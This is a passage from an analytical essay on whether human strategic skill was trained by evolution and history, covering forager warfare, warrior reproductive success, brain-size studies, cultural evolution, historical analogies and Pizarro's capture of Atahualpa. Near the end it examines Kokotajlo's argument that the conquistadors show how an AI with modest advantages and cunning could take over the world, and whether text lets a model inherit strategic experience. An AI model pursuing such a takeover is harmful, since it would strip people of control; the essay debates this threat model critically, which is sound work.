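Skeletal evidence can overstate or understate how common violence was. Archaeologists may be more eager to study and publish burials that show signs of violence, but many wounds leave no trace on bone. US Army surgeons who treated arrow wounds during the Indian Wars found that fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone.

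*Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) examined every killing in the main early accounts of 21 nomadic forager societies. The societies came from a standard anthropological sample, so that Fry and Söderberg couldn't pick the cases themselves. They found 148 lethal events. Half had personal motives, such as jealousy, insults or stolen honey. About a third (50) were between groups, but 38 of those were in one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia. In the other 20 societies, only 12 of 79 events (15%) were between groups. Ten of the 21 societies had no killing by two or more people acting together. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the violence was homicide and only a small part was war.

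Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, replied that the two studies measure different things. The earlier study estimated the share of all deaths caused by war, while Fry and Söderberg measured the share of killings that occurred in war. The Tiwi look exceptionally warlike by Fry and Söderberg's measure, but Bowles had estimated that war caused 10% of Tiwi deaths, which is below his average.

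One study gives war's share of all deaths and the other gives its share of killings, but this difference doesn't fully reconcile them. The share of deaths due to war equals the share due to killing multiplied by the share of killings that are between groups. If 15% of killings are between groups, war can cause 14% of deaths only if killing causes 93% of them. Fry and Söderberg counted events, not victims, and a raid can kill several people, so the share of victims killed by other groups may be higher. Even if it were a third, killing would have to cause 42% of all deaths, which is hard to believe of their sample, in which three societies had no recorded killings. The two studies must therefore differ in which societies they cover or in what they count as war.

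Bowles argues that the 2013 sample was unusually peaceful. All 21 societies lived under at least the formal authority of a state, which would have tried to stop raiding. The sample left out settled foragers, such as the fishing peoples of British Columbia, some of whom were extremely violent. The observations also came from a period of stable climate, while the large climate swings of the last ice age probably drove strangers into one another's territory. Fry and Söderberg also classified many revenge killings as personal even when several people carried them out. They object that Bowles counted killings of indigenous people by ranchers and settlers, but removing the two affected estimates lowers his average only to 13%.

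There are still good reasons to expect little war among nomads. Their bands are small, people move between them and have relatives in several, nobody can order anyone else to fight, and there is little to plunder.

*Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* (2025) summarises evidence that nomadic foragers fight wars, but that the scale, frequency and severity vary. *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe* (2025) describes butchered Neanderthals at Goyet, in Belgium, who were mostly women, adolescents and children. The researchers infer that another group deliberately targeted weaker members of one or more neighbouring groups. Killing between groups is therefore probably very old, though one cave can't show how common it was.

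### What winning a war selects for

Bowles wanted the 14% figure for a model of how war could favour altruism. Someone who risks death for the group is likely to leave fewer children than a companion who hangs back, so selection within the group works against bravery. But if groups with more altruists win more wars and take over the losers' land, altruism can still spread. The largest cost it can have and still spread is

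c* = 2kλ[F/(1 − F) + 1/n]

Here k is the chance that a group fights a war that destroys the loser in any given generation, and λ is how much a larger share of altruists improves a group's chance of winning. F is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups, and n is the number of people in one generation of a group.

For the Tiwi, Bowles set k at 0.2, twice the share of deaths due to war, because an average group loses half its wars. With λ = 2, F = 0.04 and n = 26, c* is 0.064. An inherited willingness to fight for others could therefore spread even if it reduced a person's expected number of children by about 6%. That is a large reduction, since without war a reduction of just 3% would shrink the share of altruists from 90% to 10% in 150 generations.

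Nobody can measure λ for prehistoric groups, and Bowles claims only that war could have had this effect. The model doesn't require war to have been common everywhere, so Fry and Söderberg's findings don't refute it.

But the trait that spreads in the model is self-sacrifice, not strategic skill. The same formula could apply to cunning if groups with more cunning members won more often. I doubt the effect would be as strong, because each extra brave fighter strengthens a group, while a raid needs only one plan, so a second good planner may add little.

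The raids that anthropologists describe also left limited room for planning. Chagnon reports in *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population* that Yanomamö raiders in the Amazon usually set out in parties of 10 to 20. They walked for up to four or five days, shot the first man they met, usually at dawn, and ran. Many parties turned back because someone had a bad dream or the enemy had moved. Surprise, numbers and nerve mattered a great deal, and the raiders had to judge distance and risk, but they did not coordinate several forces over a long campaign.

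Chimpanzees can also gain from killing their neighbours. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (2025) reports that the Ngogo community in Uganda killed members of neighbouring groups and took over territory. Afterwards its females had more infants and more of the infants survived, probably because there was more food and there were fewer hostile neighbours to kill the infants. This is good evidence that winning can improve reproduction. But a larger territory feeds the whole community, including males who did little of the fighting, so it would reward numbers and joint action at least as much as individual cunning.

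### Whether warriors left more children

If conflict trained people through individual selection, successful warriors should have had more surviving children than other men. Studies of the Yanomamö and Waorani in the Amazon and the Nyangatom in East Africa produced three different results.

Napoleon Chagnon's 1988 article covers 12 Yanomamö villages, where 44% of men aged 25 or over had taken part in a killing. It compares these men with those who had not.

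| Age | Killers | Average children | Other men | Average children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 1.0 | 78 | 0.2 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 1.6 | 58 | 0.9 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 2.8 | 61 | 2.0 |
| 41 and over | 75 | 7.0 | 46 | 4.2 |
| All | 137 | 4.9 | 243 | 1.6 |

In the bottom row, killers averaged three times as many children as other men, but most killers were over 40 and most other men were younger. If killers had only matched other men in their own age group, they would have averaged about 3.0 children. Adjusted for age group, killers had around 60% more children, and part of that difference could still reflect age differences within the oldest group.

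Chagnon's main critic, the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson, attributes the result largely to age and leadership, according to Traditions of Conflict's *Yanomami Warfare*. All the headmen in Chagnon's sample had killed, and headmen usually had several wives. Leadership could reward political skill, but a Yanomamö headman always led his village's largest descent group (or one of them, if two were equally large), so his position depended heavily on how many relatives he had. Ferguson also rejects the idea that these villages preserved a Stone Age way of life. In *History Explanation and War among the Yanomami* (2015), he disputes that their world was untouched by wider history and that competition for women drove their wars.

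The figures also cover only living men, so they leave out any man who died on his first raid and may never have had children. Chagnon answers that most recent victims were women or young men who had probably never killed anyone. That suggests established killers weren't dying in large numbers, but it doesn't show how many young men died trying to become killers.

Stephen Beckerman and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of the Waorani of Ecuador, who were even more violent than the Yanomamö before missionaries persuaded them to stop. According to Penn State's account of the work, *Warriors do not always get the girl* (2009), the database of 95 men included dead warriors, and the researchers ranked the men by number of raids. The most aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder men, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age.

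Beckerman and colleagues think the difference comes from how the two peoples fought. Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals in which a successful warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani took revenge for events in their grandparents' time and tried to wipe out the other side, and by 1958 they were heading toward extinction as a people. *When cooperation begets cooperation* adds that two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of Waorani raids until revenge attackers killed them both.

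Glowacki and Wrangham, in *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, found that raiding had a reproductive benefit that took decades to appear. They studied 120 men among the Nyangatom, herders on the border of Ethiopia and South Sudan who raid their neighbours for livestock. Among the 91 younger men, those who raided more had no more wives or children than those who raided less. But among the 29 elders, the 11 whom others remembered as prolific raiders had more of both than the rest.

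The likely explanation is that marriage costs more than 30 cattle. A young raider usually has to give the animals he captures to his father or uncles. In return he gains a claim on their herds, which he can use later to marry another wife. This delay would make it hard for a young man to learn from experience that raiding benefits him, but it makes little difference to natural selection, which depends on the total number of children. The sample again included only survivors.

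Glowacki and Wrangham looked separately at men who had led large battle raids, sometimes with hundreds of participants. Leaders coordinated the fighters and gave tactical advice, so this analysis is the closest any of the three studies comes to testing whether strategists had more children. They found that leaders had no reliable advantage in wives or children, but with only nine leaders, they could easily have missed a real one.

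Mixed results like these imply a weak training signal, even if war had large effects in each society. Suppose a trait gives its carriers 5% more children in every generation. After 100 generations, they will be about 130 times as numerous relative to everyone else. If the trait instead gives them 5% more children in 60 generations and 5% fewer in the other 40, most of the selection cancels out, and they will be only 2.4 times as numerous.

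The three studies also measured who killed or raided, which depends on courage, anger, kinship and opportunity as well as skill. Whether fighting led to more children depended on local customs about revenge and cattle. An inborn rule such as "raid often" would have worked for some peoples and been disastrous for others. Selection should therefore favour people who can find out what their own society rewards, which fits the view that humans evolved to learn.

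None of these peoples were nomadic foragers, either. The Yanomamö and Waorani grew crops, and the Nyangatom had automatic weapons. Glowacki and Wrangham mention one study of the Aché of Paraguay, who had lived as foragers. It found that killers' children were more likely to survive, but it didn't separate killings within the group from killings in war.

### Rivalry without war

The social brain hypothesis concerns rivalry among people who live together, so it doesn't depend on war. Such rivalry is far more frequent than war and usually not fatal.

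Chagnon describes how Yanomamö contests escalated. Men started with shouting matches, then took turns pounding each other's chests or slapping each other's sides, and then moved on to clubs, axes and finally arrows. Only the arrows were normally meant to kill. A man could therefore lose many contests, learn from them and try again, much as he could in a simulator.

A reputation for retaliating also mattered. After raiders killed one village's headman in 1965, his people refused to retaliate for about a year and sought refuge with neighbouring groups. Their hosts took this for cowardice and began to seduce the visitors' wives or take them by force. The group regained its independence only after it started raiding again. Someone who could judge when to retaliate, and when others would, had an advantage. But Chagnon couldn't confirm that retaliating protected a man's family, because killers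 had lost about as many close relatives to violence as other men had. He suggests this was because deterrence protected everyone in the group and close relatives often lived in other villages.

Across primates, everyday aggression and killing seem to have evolved separately. *Origins of violence* (2026) reports that species with more of one kind of lethal aggression tended to have more of the others, but species with frequent mild aggression weren't more likely to kill. So even if Fry and Söderberg are right that war was rare among our ancestors, everyday rivalry could still have affected how their minds evolved.

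### Brain size, groups and fruit

If this rivalry selected for intelligence, species with more complicated social lives should have larger brains. In *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates* (1992), the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared each species' typical group size with its neocortex ratio, the size of the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) divided by that of the rest of the brain. The ratio accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in group size. The relationship is roughly

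log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ R

where N is group size and R is the neocortex ratio. The human ratio of about 4.1 gives a group of 148 people, the origin of the popular claim that a person can maintain about 150 relationships.

A correlation like this can also arise from diet, because food affects both how many animals can live together and how much energy their brains can use. DeCasien, Williams and Higham tested this in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), using data on more than 140 primate species. After allowing for body size and how closely the species were related, they found that diet predicted brain size better than group size or other social measures did. Fruit-eaters had about 25% more brain tissue than leaf-eaters of the same body size. Fruit ripens at different times in scattered places, so finding it may take more memory and planning than finding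 leaves. Fruit also provides more energy.

Later studies again found some effect of social life on primate brain size. *Why big brains?* (2021) found that all the best statistical models for primates included diet, but it also linked total brain size to two measures of social life. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) concluded that shifts to more complex societies led to larger brains and shifts to eating leaves led to smaller ones. They suggest that digesting leaves takes energy that would otherwise be available for the brain. If so, the intelligence needed to find fruit doesn't fully explain why fruit-eaters have larger brains than leaf-eaters.

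Brain size is a crude measure of what a brain can do. In *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013) tested 96 lemurs from six species directly. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task, in which they competed with a person for food, but not on a nonsocial task. This is some of the better evidence for the social brain hypothesis, because the advantage was in a skill that group life would be expected to require. However, it comes from only six species, and lemurs are distant relatives of humans.

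For humans in particular, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to work out causes with a mathematical model. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (2018) treats the brain as an expensive organ that has to produce enough energy to justify its upkeep. Individuals in the model divide their energy between brain, reproduction and the rest of the body as they grow, and use the skills that the brain provides to overcome four kinds of challenge. The model produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies when the challenges had these shares:

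| Challenge | Share |
|---|---|
| Ecological (one person against nature) | 60% |
| Cooperative (people together against nature) | 30% |
| Competition between groups | 10% |
| Competition between individuals | 0% |

The last row is a serious problem for the claim that people became clever by outwitting their companions. Cooperation also tended to reduce brain size in the model, because people who can rely on a companion's skills don't need to develop as many of their own.

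These percentages describe the mix of challenges in a simplified model, not how much of the brain each challenge built. A rival who can become an ally the next day fits more than one category. González-Forero's later paper, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), questions whether selection favoured large brains directly. In its model, the human brain grew because its size was genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles, and a demanding environment and apparently culture helped create that link. If so, a large brain would be poor evidence that selection favoured any particular mental skill.

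### What children do better than chimpanzees

Comparing the abilities of people and other apes avoids the problem of interpreting brain size. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that works. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following a pointing finger or working out what someone was trying to do.

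The children and the chimpanzees both averaged 68% correct on the physical tasks, and the orangutans averaged 59%. The children averaged 74% on the social tasks, against 36% for the chimpanzees and 33% for the orangutans. If evolution had simply given humans more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

The comparison was not entirely fair to the apes, because the person demonstrating or pointing was human. The children had also spent two and a half years with adults who talked to them and pointed at things, so some of their advantage was probably learned. Still, the pattern is striking, and it counts against the idea that evolution made humans better learners in every way. The social tasks tested whether a child could learn from people, communicate with them and understand their aims. These skills help a strategist, but the tasks included little deception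 or bargaining.

Chimpanzees did better than people on a test of pure competition. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions*, Martin, Bhui and colleagues (2014) had pairs of chimpanzees play simple games against each other on touch screens. Each chimpanzee chose left or right without seeing the other's choice. One won food if the choices matched, and the other won if they differed, as in hide-and-seek.

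Game theory predicts how often each player should choose left when both guess accurately what the other will do. Suppose a seeker gets three pieces of apple for finding the hider on the left and one on the right, while the hider gets two for escaping on either side. If the hider goes left with probability p, looking left is worth 3p to the seeker and looking right is worth 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/4, so the hider should go left a quarter of the time. The seeker should look left half the time, even though the left offers a bigger prize, because a hider could exploit any other habit. This pair of strategies is called an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

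The chimpanzees' choices came extremely close to the predicted frequencies and changed as predicted when the rewards changed. Two groups of people played under similar conditions, without talking and at first without knowing their opponent's rewards, and their choices were further from the predictions. The chimpanzees also responded more to earlier rounds than the people did.

This doesn't make chimpanzees better strategists in general. Equilibrium play protects a player from exploitation but doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. The games also had no alliances, promises or long plans. Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may have kept, or may practise, a specialised ability to adjust their choices during competition. If chimpanzees kept an ability that people partly lost, then the 280,000 generations of the human branch did not improve it. If practice explains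 the result, we can learn little from it about inheritance.

Chimpanzees can also compete by being generous. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) let two chimpanzees make offers to a third, who could accept only one. The rivals raised their offers as the trials went on, so some sensitivity to competition for partners is probably older than our species.

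### How much of the training was in strategy

The evidence supports some selection for dealing with rivals, but much of it may have happened before the human lineage began. Apes can compete for partners, mix their choices unpredictably and gain territory by attacking together. Young children differ most clearly from chimpanzees in their skill at learning from other people and understanding what they want. Selection for foraging is a better supported explanation of brain size than selection for strategy. Even in Bowles's model, war selects for self-sacrifice rather than for skill at planning.

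Cooperation and strategy overlap because holding a coalition together requires understanding what allies want. The idea that evolution and history trained human strategic skill is therefore most plausible for coalition politics and negotiation. It is much weaker for planning campaigns, where the only direct comparison found no reliable reproductive benefit for raid leaders, and weaker still for running a large company or an economy.

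Selection for cooperation could have contributed to those skills in another way. A child who copies others easily can learn something about war without fighting in one, if someone who has fought is willing to teach.

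## What recorded history passes on

When a chimpanzee dies, most of what it learned about its rivals is lost, but a person can tell a nephew which neighbours break their promises, and the nephew can tell his own children. Over generations, people copy, teach, drop and improve knowledge and practices. This is called cultural evolution, and it passes on what one generation learned without any change in the genes.

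If culture carried enough about strategy, a modern minister could benefit from thousands of years of training that is not stored in the genome. Some of that training requires no understanding, since groups that fight badly may disappear or copy the winners even if nobody knows why they lost. People can also learn in a very different way, by studying past conflicts and drawing conclusions from them.

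### How much faster than genes?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as natural selection. He assumes that a learning brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning reaches the next generation, about 120,000 adjustments survive. He counts natural selection as making one adjustment per generation.

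Pope uses the figure to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. Before culture, what each individual learned was lost at death, so a species that could pass on even a little of it would advance rapidly. Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, so the human example is no reason to expect a similar jump from AI.

The explanation is convincing, but the number is not. The table uses the earlier estimates of how many bits selection adds and assumes that each surviving brain adjustment is worth one bit. On those assumptions, culture would need less than 50 years to match all 280,000 generations of selection on the human branch. But a brain adjustment and a round of selection aren't comparable units, because selection acts on thousands of people at once and can change many genes in one generation.

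| Gain from selection per generation | Culture's advantage if 1 part in 10,000 survives | If 1 part in 10 million survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits (Worden, brain only) | 1,200,000 times | 1,200 times |
| 1 bit (in effect, Pope's assumption) | 120,000 times | 120 times |
| 600 bits (Hledík and colleagues, upper limit) | 200 times | 0.2 times |
| 77,000 bits (MacKay, with sex) | 1.6 times | 0.002 times |

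Nobody has measured what share of people's learning survives them. Pope cautiously guesses one part in 10,000, which may be too low for cooking but too high for a commander's sense of when troops are about to run. People also learn many of the same things, such as how to walk. And each generation has to relearn old lessons before it can add to them, whereas cells copy genes automatically and almost perfectly.

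Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts, such as arrowheads, clay pipes and longhouses, with 503 rates of change in animals' bodies. Over 1,000 years, a typical artefact measurement changed by about 42% and a typical body measurement by about 6%. Culture changed almost six times as fast over that period, but only 1.5 times as fast over a single year. The animals included many short-lived species, so the gap is wider when measured per generation.

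This supports Pope on the direction but not the size. It is a rough test, because the width of an arrowhead can change through fashion alone, and a clever alliance leaves nothing to measure.

Cultures can also lose skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Lecture slides by the anthropologist Daniel Hruschka list skills that the Tasmanians probably lost afterwards, including making bone tools, cold-weather clothing and fishing spears. Joseph Henrich argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that a small, isolated population has too few experts to learn from, so copying errors build up faster than improvements. Other researchers dispute that population size explains the losses. On either view, a skill preserved only through memory and practice can be lost, and before writing, all knowledge of strategy was preserved that way.

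### Groups that vanish and groups that copy

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how quickly competition between groups could spread a useful practice. They used records of clan warfare in New Guinea, where a defeated clan often ceased to exist. They found that between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%, according to Peter Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle*. They concluded that a practice that helped its group could spread to most groups in a population in 500 to 1,000 years.

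Selection between clans is slow even when a practice makes defeat impossible. Suppose one clan in 100 has such a practice, and the surviving clans divide the empty land in proportion to their numbers. If a share e of the other clans disappears each generation, the ratio of clans with the practice to clans without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e) each generation. At the median rate, the practice takes 37 generations, or about 930 years, to reach 90% of clans. At the highest rate it takes 450 years, and at the lowest more than 10,000. No real practice makes defeat impossible, so selection alone would be even slower.

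That is faster than genetic evolution but far too slow for anything that changes as quickly as weapons or alliances. A way of defending a hilltop village would be out of date long before it had spread.

Even these rates may exaggerate how much training New Guinea's wars provided, because a lot of conflict can produce very little training. Among the Mae Enga, one of the peoples in the data, about 35% of men died of war-related causes and 18% of clans disappeared each generation. But Turchin points out that most members of a beaten clan survived and moved in with relatives in other clans, which had the same language and customs. The wars destroyed clans without replacing one culture with another, and more than 1,000 languages survive on the island.

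People copy a practice faster when they can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with fishing gangs. A gang can see the radio antennas on its neighbours' boats and buy its own. It can't see a good bookkeeping system, which might spread only because gangs without one go out of business. In war, an army that has faced cavalry knows what it lacks, but a rival's judgement about when to negotiate is harder to see and so harder to copy.

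*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to whole states. Its simulation divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide and put a small independent community in each farming square. A community could have institutions that help very large groups cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy, but these took resources to maintain and were easier to lose than to gain. Communities attacked their neighbours, and those with more territory and more such institutions were more likely to win. A conquered square might then adopt the victor's institutions. This became more likely as military technology spread from the Eurasian grasslands, where nomads rode horses.

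The researchers compared the simulated empires with maps of real ones from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states existed. When they removed the spread of military technology from the model, it accounted for only 16%.

The later study *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used data on 373 past societies to test 17 possible causes of growth in the size and complexity of states, in more than 100,000 combinations. Agriculture and military technology explained this growth much better than trade, irrigation, religion or class conflict. The strongest single influence was the spread of iron and cavalry. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of over a million square kilometres appeared three or four centuries after cavalry did.

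These results make it likely that war selected for large, well-organised states, but the evidence is limited. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the same database, Seshat. A similar model in Bennett's *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022) matched the historical record only after it included several chance technological advances in particular regions.

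The 2013 model also leaves out rulers' skill, since only size and institutions decide who wins. A state could benefit from centuries of this selection and still have an incompetent ruler. Some institutions do improve strategic judgement, however. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argue in *Democracies at War* (2002) that democracies tend to win their wars partly because leaders who expect to answer to voters for a defeat choose their wars more carefully. If so, a mediocre leader could make better decisions without having learned anything from the past, because having to answer to voters discourages bad ones.

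The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubts that selection explains much about culture. As *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises the criticism, people learn from many others and from their own trials, so a practice has no clear parent and selection has no distinct lineages to act on. This is a much bigger problem for the view that culture works like genes than for the claim that history trained strategists. A young officer who combines several veterans' advice with his own experience is still learning from past wars, and probably learning more than if he had copied one veteran exactly.

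### Leaders who study the past

People can learn a lesson in an afternoon of deliberate study, and writing can preserve it for centuries while nobody needs it. The economic historian Avner Greif describes how merchants in medieval Genoa relied on personal reputation until their trade grew too large for them to keep track of one another. They then adopted a formal legal system modelled on Roman law. Earlier generations of merchants had not needed to keep practising Roman law, because the Church had preserved it.

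Political leaders consult the past, but often badly. The political scientist Robert Jervis called a historical analogy "a useful shortcut to rationality" but said it also hides how the present case differs from the old one. He thought the US Air Force was always likely to learn little from the Second World War about the limits of strategic bombing, because its independence from the army depended on bombing being decisive. SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a collection of study notes for US Air Force officers, quotes both passages.

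The best-studied example is the American decision to fight in Vietnam. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to find out how the officials had reasoned in 1965. Three precedents dominated their reasoning. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, which failed to satisfy him. In Korea from 1950, American troops had saved the South, but China entered the war when the Americans advanced too far north. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated the French.

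The lesson drawn from Munich was that giving way would lead to a bigger war later, and the lesson drawn from Korea was that intervention could work if it didn't provoke China. Together, these lessons supported what President Johnson did, which was to bomb North Vietnam gradually and send ground troops to the South without invading the North. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued from Dien Bien Phu that the United States could lose as France had. Others replied that America was far stronger than France.

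Ball's analogy turned out to be the best guide, but nothing in the historical record marked it as the right one. All three cases resembled Vietnam in some ways, and three cases can't settle much when they differ in dozens of respects, including terrain, the enemy's aims and the quality of the local government. AlphaZero could play on from similar positions thousands of times and learn which differences mattered, but Johnson's advisers couldn't replay Munich with a firmer Chamberlain to see whether the outcome changed.

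Leaders have applied the lessons of Munich widely. Levy (2009), in *Learning and foreign policy*, notes that Harry Truman invoked them over Korea, Anthony Eden over Suez and John Kennedy over the Cuban missiles. Truman's decision led to a costly stalemate that preserved South Korea, Eden's to a humiliating British withdrawal and Kennedy's to a settlement in which both sides gave something up. Since the same lessons were applied to all three crises, they could not have been used to predict how each would end. The military strategist Jeffrey Record considers the use of Munich in Southeast Asia in 1965 the worst misuse of the analogy.

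The analogies may not have influenced these decisions. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* points out that politicians also invoke lessons to win support for policies they already favour. Khong's documents are evidence against this as a full explanation, since they show officials making the same comparisons in private. But people also try to persuade their colleagues, and an official who wanted to intervene for other reasons would have found Munich a more useful comparison than Dien Bien Phu.

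Studying history may still be useful. Researchers tend to examine famous disasters, so they may miss cases where a good analogy helped a leader avoid a war. The evidence does show, however, that a long record is not the same as a lot of training. The record may cover thousands of wars, but a decision-maker often uses two or three, usually from living memory, and gets no correction until it is too late.

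### Pizarro and Atahualpa

A 1532 encounter in Peru is often used to show what a written record can do. Francisco Pizarro had landed with 168 Spanish soldiers, according to *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a 2020 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Atahualpa ruled an empire of perhaps ten million people and had tens of thousands of soldiers camped near the town of Cajamarca. He also had experience of war, as his forces had just captured his half-brother Huáscar after a civil war that began in 1529, according to Listverse (2014).

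Pizarro invited Atahualpa to meet him in the town square on 16 November and hid his men in the buildings around it. Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants, who carried few weapons or none. A friar called on him to accept Christianity and handed him a prayer book, which Atahualpa threw to the ground. The Spaniards then fired their guns, charged on horseback and killed thousands of people in a couple of hours. By Spanish accounts, no Spaniards died. Pizarro seized Atahualpa, collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and had him executed the following year.

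In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond includes writing, along with horses, steel weapons and disease, in his explanation of why Atahualpa walked into the trap. The Spaniards came from a literate society with accounts of thousands of years of wars and of Hernán Cortés's recent conquest of Mexico, where Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage in 1519. Atahualpa had never heard of Cortés, Mexico or any invasion from overseas. Most of what he knew about Pizarro's men came from an envoy who had visited them on the march and thought them poor fighters.

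This is close to an ideal case for the view that history trains strategists. Both leaders were experienced and ruthless, and one had access to a much longer record. But Pizarro couldn't read, and after more than 20 years in the Americas he could have learned about Cortés from conversation. The historian Matthew Restall also writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that Spaniards regularly seized local rulers in the Caribbean and Central America well before Cortés reached Mexico. Pizarro may have been following the ordinary practice of conquistadors, which he had learned by taking part in it.

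Atahualpa's ignorance is the stronger half of Diamond's argument, but he lacked one piece of news rather than a body of written history. A traveller from Mexico could have warned him that the Spanish kidnapped kings at parleys, and he would then probably have brought armed troops or stayed in camp. The Incas kept records on knotted cords and had excellent messengers, but no news of Mexico had reached them.

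The Incas learned quickly once they had experience of their own. In 1536 Atahualpa's half-brother Manco led a huge rebellion. His commanders had seen what horsemen could do on open ground, so they trapped Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges and rolled boulders down on them, killing nearly everyone in several columns. They developed these tactics in about four years, without a simulator or a book. But while gaining that experience they had lost an emperor and his capital, Cuzco, which they never got back.

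Kokotajlo instead uses the Spanish successes to argue that an AI would not need to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over the world. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, each overcame much larger powers with a fairly modest advantage in technology. Kokotajlo suspects that the rest of their advantage was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had because they or their countrymen had done similar things before. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and gone home.

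Critics replied that epidemics were the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Kokotajlo answered that disease didn't help Afonso, whose opponents had lived with the same illnesses for centuries. He limited his conclusion to periods of chaos for a time, but dropped that limit after reading three histories of the conquests. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

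Restall raises a more serious challenge in his book by questioning whether small forces did the conquering. When Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, according to Kokotajlo's essay. In Peru, Pizarro's own men did most of the fighting in the ambush at Cajamarca, but afterward peoples whom the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, fought beside the Spaniards for their own reasons. Native allies also helped the Spaniards hold Cuzco in 1536. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

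Kokotajlo reasonably counts winning allies as part of the Spaniards' cunning. But the Huanca also made a sensible strategic choice in using well-armed foreigners to get rid of the Incas. Much of the skill that brought down the empire was therefore local, and came from generations of dealing with the Incas rather than from European books.

Kokotajlo writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures for every success. Pánfilo de Narváez fits this claim poorly. He had seen Cortés's methods at close range, since Cortés defeated him in Mexico in 1520, took over his army and left him with one eye. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, which had no emperor to capture and no treasury to seize. Four of them survived. Narváez had much the same record to draw on as Pizarro, but it didn't save him in Florida, where the analogy with Mexico was wrong.

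The conquests show that a small group can bring down a large state if that state is divided and has never met such an opponent, but they are weaker evidence that inherited experience made the difference. Kokotajlo accepts that no AI would have practised taking over a world, and suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience, while according to the simulator objection it can't. Pizarro's success can't settle this disagreement, because he had decades of experience.

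### Text as inherited experience

A language model can take in far more of the historical record than any strategist could read. If past conflict trained human strategists, and if enough of what it taught them is in writing, a machine doesn't have to fight the wars again to learn it. This is a strong reply to the practical version of the simulator objection, because other people have already borne the losses of the real trials, and the results are very easy to copy.

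AlphaStar is an encouraging precedent, because recorded human games got it past obstacles that trial and error alone could hardly overcome. But those recordings were complete, and the program could then play millions more games to find out where the human players had been wrong. A history of the Vietnam War can describe what Johnson did and what happened next, but not what would have happened if he had listened to Ball.

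The record also leaves out much of what strategists know. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in 1982 that a firm's competence lies largely in routines and skills that its employees can't fully describe, which makes it hard for competitors to copy. An experienced negotiator who senses that the other side is about to give way may also be unable to fully explain how. A model trained on text learns from the negotiator's memoirs, which probably concentrate on what is easy to put into words or flattering to remember.

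Most of what was written down came from the winners. Pizarro's secretary, Francisco de Xerez, published an account of Cajamarca in 1534. Manco's son Titu Cusi dictated the best-known Inca version in 1570. In it, Atahualpa threw down the Spaniards' book because they had earlier poured away a ceremonial drink he offered them. A reader of Xerez could conclude that Atahualpa was arrogant, while a reader of Titu Cusi could conclude that he was responding to an insult from Pizarro's men. Readers could draw different lessons from the two accounts about how to conduct a first meeting, but Titu Cusi's remained an unpublished manuscript for centuries.

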